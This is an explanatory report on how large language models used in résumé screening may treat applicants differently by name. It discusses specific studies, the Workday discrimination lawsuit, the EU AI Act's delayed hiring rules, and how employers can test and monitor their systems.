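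With only seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship. Noise also inflates the neutrality measure, which is based on absolute differences. With 30 stories per occupation, a model that was equally likely to choose male and female characters would still score about 0.15 instead of zero.

Results on the realistic tasks were not very consistent with one another either. A model's bias in bedtime stories poorly predicted its bias in language exercises. A test therefore has to resemble the particular use that matters, not just be realistic.

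The study by Lum and colleagues is only indirect evidence about screening. They gave the model an occupation and observed which gender it chose, whereas a screening model receives information about a person and makes a decision. A model that usually writes about male engineers may still recommend a qualified woman for an engineering job. The tasks also contained no applicant or qualifications, and the researchers lengthened what the model wrote rather than the file it read. The study is a good reason to doubt that a standard bias score predicts a name effect in hiring, but it doesn't show that a test with one set of résumés fails to predict results with another.

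### When one model summarises and another decides

Many screening systems have several stages. One model may summarise a résumé for a second model or a recruiter to read. A name can affect the final decision even if the reader of the summary never sees it.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,073 invented résumés covering 232 job titles. The researchers varied the names to suggest eight combinations of race and gender. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, compared each résumé with real job advertisements and wrote nearly a million summaries.

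Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant's experience suited the job. The prompt told the models to use neutral references such as "they", and 99.6% of the summaries left out the applicant's first name. The facts, length and general tone hardly changed with the name. But the three open models made large changes to the wording of the assessment more often when the name changed than when the researchers repeated the request with the same name. GPT-4o-mini showed little difference.

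In one example, Llama assessed the same résumé for a chief executive position under different names. It wrote that the candidate had "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's, and listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" when the name was a Black man's. The first wording describes an ability, while the second describes responsibilities.

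Nghiem and colleagues then had two models judge each applicant's fit for the job on a scale of 1 to 10, based on the résumé, the assessment sentence or the whole summary. The next table gives results for summaries written by Google's Gemma. The last column shows how often the same applicant's ratings under two names fell on opposite sides of a cut-off of 6.

| Judge | Material | Applicants whose scores varied by at least 2 points | Pairs of names with different decisions |
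|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Assessment sentence only | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Assessment sentence only | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the judges read résumés, their average scores differed significantly between groups. When they read only the assessment sentence, the group differences were negligible, but individual applicants' scores varied more, which a standard comparison of group averages would not have shown.

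The higher variation is weak evidence that names caused the changes, since eight summaries written under one name would also differ. Of the cases where the wording changed unusually much between names, between 72% and 88% also changed unusually much when the name stayed the same. Changing the name seems mostly to affect assessments that are already unstable. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that an employer could repeat each request under the applicant's own name and send unstable cases to a person for review.

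The whole summary is the more realistic condition, and its results are less worrying. Using the whole summary increased the share of changed decisions for Gemma but reduced it for GPT-4o-mini. The effect was clearer in the tenth of cases where the assessment's wording varied most. In those cases, scores based on the whole summary varied by at least 2 points for 15.2% of applicants, compared with 7.2% when the judges read the résumé.

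Even within one experiment, more information did not have a single effect. Large changes were less common in longer résumés for most combinations of model and measure, but more common for applicants who had held more jobs. They were also generally less common when the résumé matched the job well, which fits the example of borderline applicants.

The experiment used invented résumés and model judges, and no recruiters checked the results. Its main lesson for testing is that researchers have to change the name at the start and rerun the whole system, because the last stage has no name to replace.

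Later stages of hiring can also reduce a gap. If a summary tool passes 40% of applications under one name and 38% under another, and a recruiter interviews half of those that pass under each name, the gap falls from 2 percentage points to 1. If the recruiter sees the name and responds to it, the gap could grow or reverse.

### A name effect is not a difference in selection rates

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. These audits measure something different from a name effect. They compare how often a tool selects real applicants from different groups, usually as an impact ratio:

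impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

The ratio includes every difference between the groups' applications, such as experience and education. A name-substitution test holds all of these constant. The two measures can therefore disagree, as they do for these two invented employers:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio | Advantage of a White name |
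|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 30% | 24% | 0.80 | 0 points |
| Employer B | 30% | 30% | 1.00 | 2 points |

Employer A's tool ignores names but rewards a kind of work experience that fewer Black applicants have. A name test would find no effect, even though the job might not require that experience. Employer B's tool penalizes Black applicants' names. Its Black applicants are better qualified on average, and the tool would select 32% of them if it treated their names equally. The impact ratio makes this tool look fair because the stronger qualifications offset the penalty.

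The Texas teaching applications are a real example of why both measures are useful. After Gaebler and colleagues removed names and other obvious signs of identity, group differences remained in GPT-3.5's ratings. A selection-rate audit would pick up those differences, but a name test would miss them.

### What does the Workday case turn on?

The lawsuit against Workday is about selection rates more than names. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the judge rejected claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

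No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. The case has reached this point in several steps:

- In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal bar at this stage was low.
- In June 2026, she let most of the amended complaint proceed, including claims under California law. The hosts of Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a law firm's podcast, describe the ruling as mainly procedural.
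- In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked her to certify the case as a class action.
- On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed that request and asked her to dissolve the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that she had not yet ruled on the age group.

The hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

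The plaintiffs' statistics concern a deployed product. According to a later episode of the podcast from Duane Morris, their experts found that rejection rates for Black applicants differed from expected rates by more than 18 standard deviations, and those for women by more than 15. These figures make chance an implausible explanation, but they don't show how large the gaps are, because a gap of the same size spans more standard deviations when there are more applications. If two groups of a million applicants each have a rejection rate near 90%, a gap of less than 0.8 percentage points reaches 18 standard deviations. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the gap would have to be about 7.6 points.

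A gap could also come from the employers' decisions or the applicants' qualifications. Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions and configure the software differently. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the company's filings, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also says applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

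That comparison is less persuasive than it sounds, since most applications fail with or without the software. It would be more useful to know whether the gap between groups was wider at the employers that had enabled the feature. A better test would compare the same employers before and after they turned it on, as Agan and Starr did with employers that stopped asking about criminal records.

A name-substitution test of the product could support the plaintiffs' case by identifying one cause of a disparity, but a null result would not refute it, because replacing Mobley's name would leave other cues in place. The plaintiffs argue that his résumé could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that the judge also refused to drop a claim about indirect indicators such as employment gaps, which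 could affect people with disabilities.

Tests of general chatbots are weaker evidence still. The Workday case concerns three features. One compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job advertisement, another scores how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third searches for past applicants. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's statement that two companies built the features and trained them on different data. Finding a name effect in GPT-5.4-mini or Claude would not show that any of these features has one.

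### What will European employers have to monitor?

Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates are high-risk, but the Act's main duties for these systems do not apply yet. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for hiring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

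Employers will then have to tell workers about a high-risk system, provide human oversight, keep logs and monitor for discriminatory effects, according to National Law Review's *EU Nears Approval of Agreement to Delay Rules for AI Use* (2026). Having a person approve each decision will not necessarily exempt an employer, because the European Commission's draft guidance considers how much the system actually influences the decision, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

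The Act generally doesn't apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the deadline unless someone significantly modifies them. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay exempt indefinitely.

Monitoring for discriminatory effects requires data on real applicants' outcomes by group. Employers often lack this data, and European law restricts the use of data on characteristics such as ethnicity. Mondaq reports that the 2026 amendment now allows organisations that provide or use any AI system to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An employer could run a name-substitution test before launch without sensitive data about applicants, but the test would not replace monitoring afterwards.

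### Testing the product itself

The Workday plaintiffs' figures describe a product in use, but they come from one side of a lawsuit and do not isolate the effect of a name. Workday says it tests its products for bias, but a company's own test is hard to interpret unless the company publishes the applications, settings and results.

Other research comes close to deployed products. Eloundou and colleagues used real ChatGPT requests, so they had a realistic mix of cases, but they studied advice to users rather than applicant screening. Webster's tests of AI platforms concerned hiring.

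An employer could estimate the name effect in its system by drawing a random sample of recent applications and running each through the complete system under several names. A random sample would include clear-cut and borderline applicants in roughly the proportions the employer receives. The test would need to use the employer's usual prompt, settings and cut-off, and it should record the result at every stage, including any decision by a recruiter.

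If few applications are borderline, a random sample will provide little information about the cases where names matter most. The employer could test extra borderline applications and then reduce their weight in the average. In the example at the start, borderline applicants might make up half the test sample but would count for only 15% of the result. This test would estimate how many applicants an effect touched, and the crossed design described earlier would help identify which part of the prompt caused it.

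The employer should also compare selection rates among the real applicants. Both results could go out of date if the vendor replaces the model or a recruiter rewrites the prompt.
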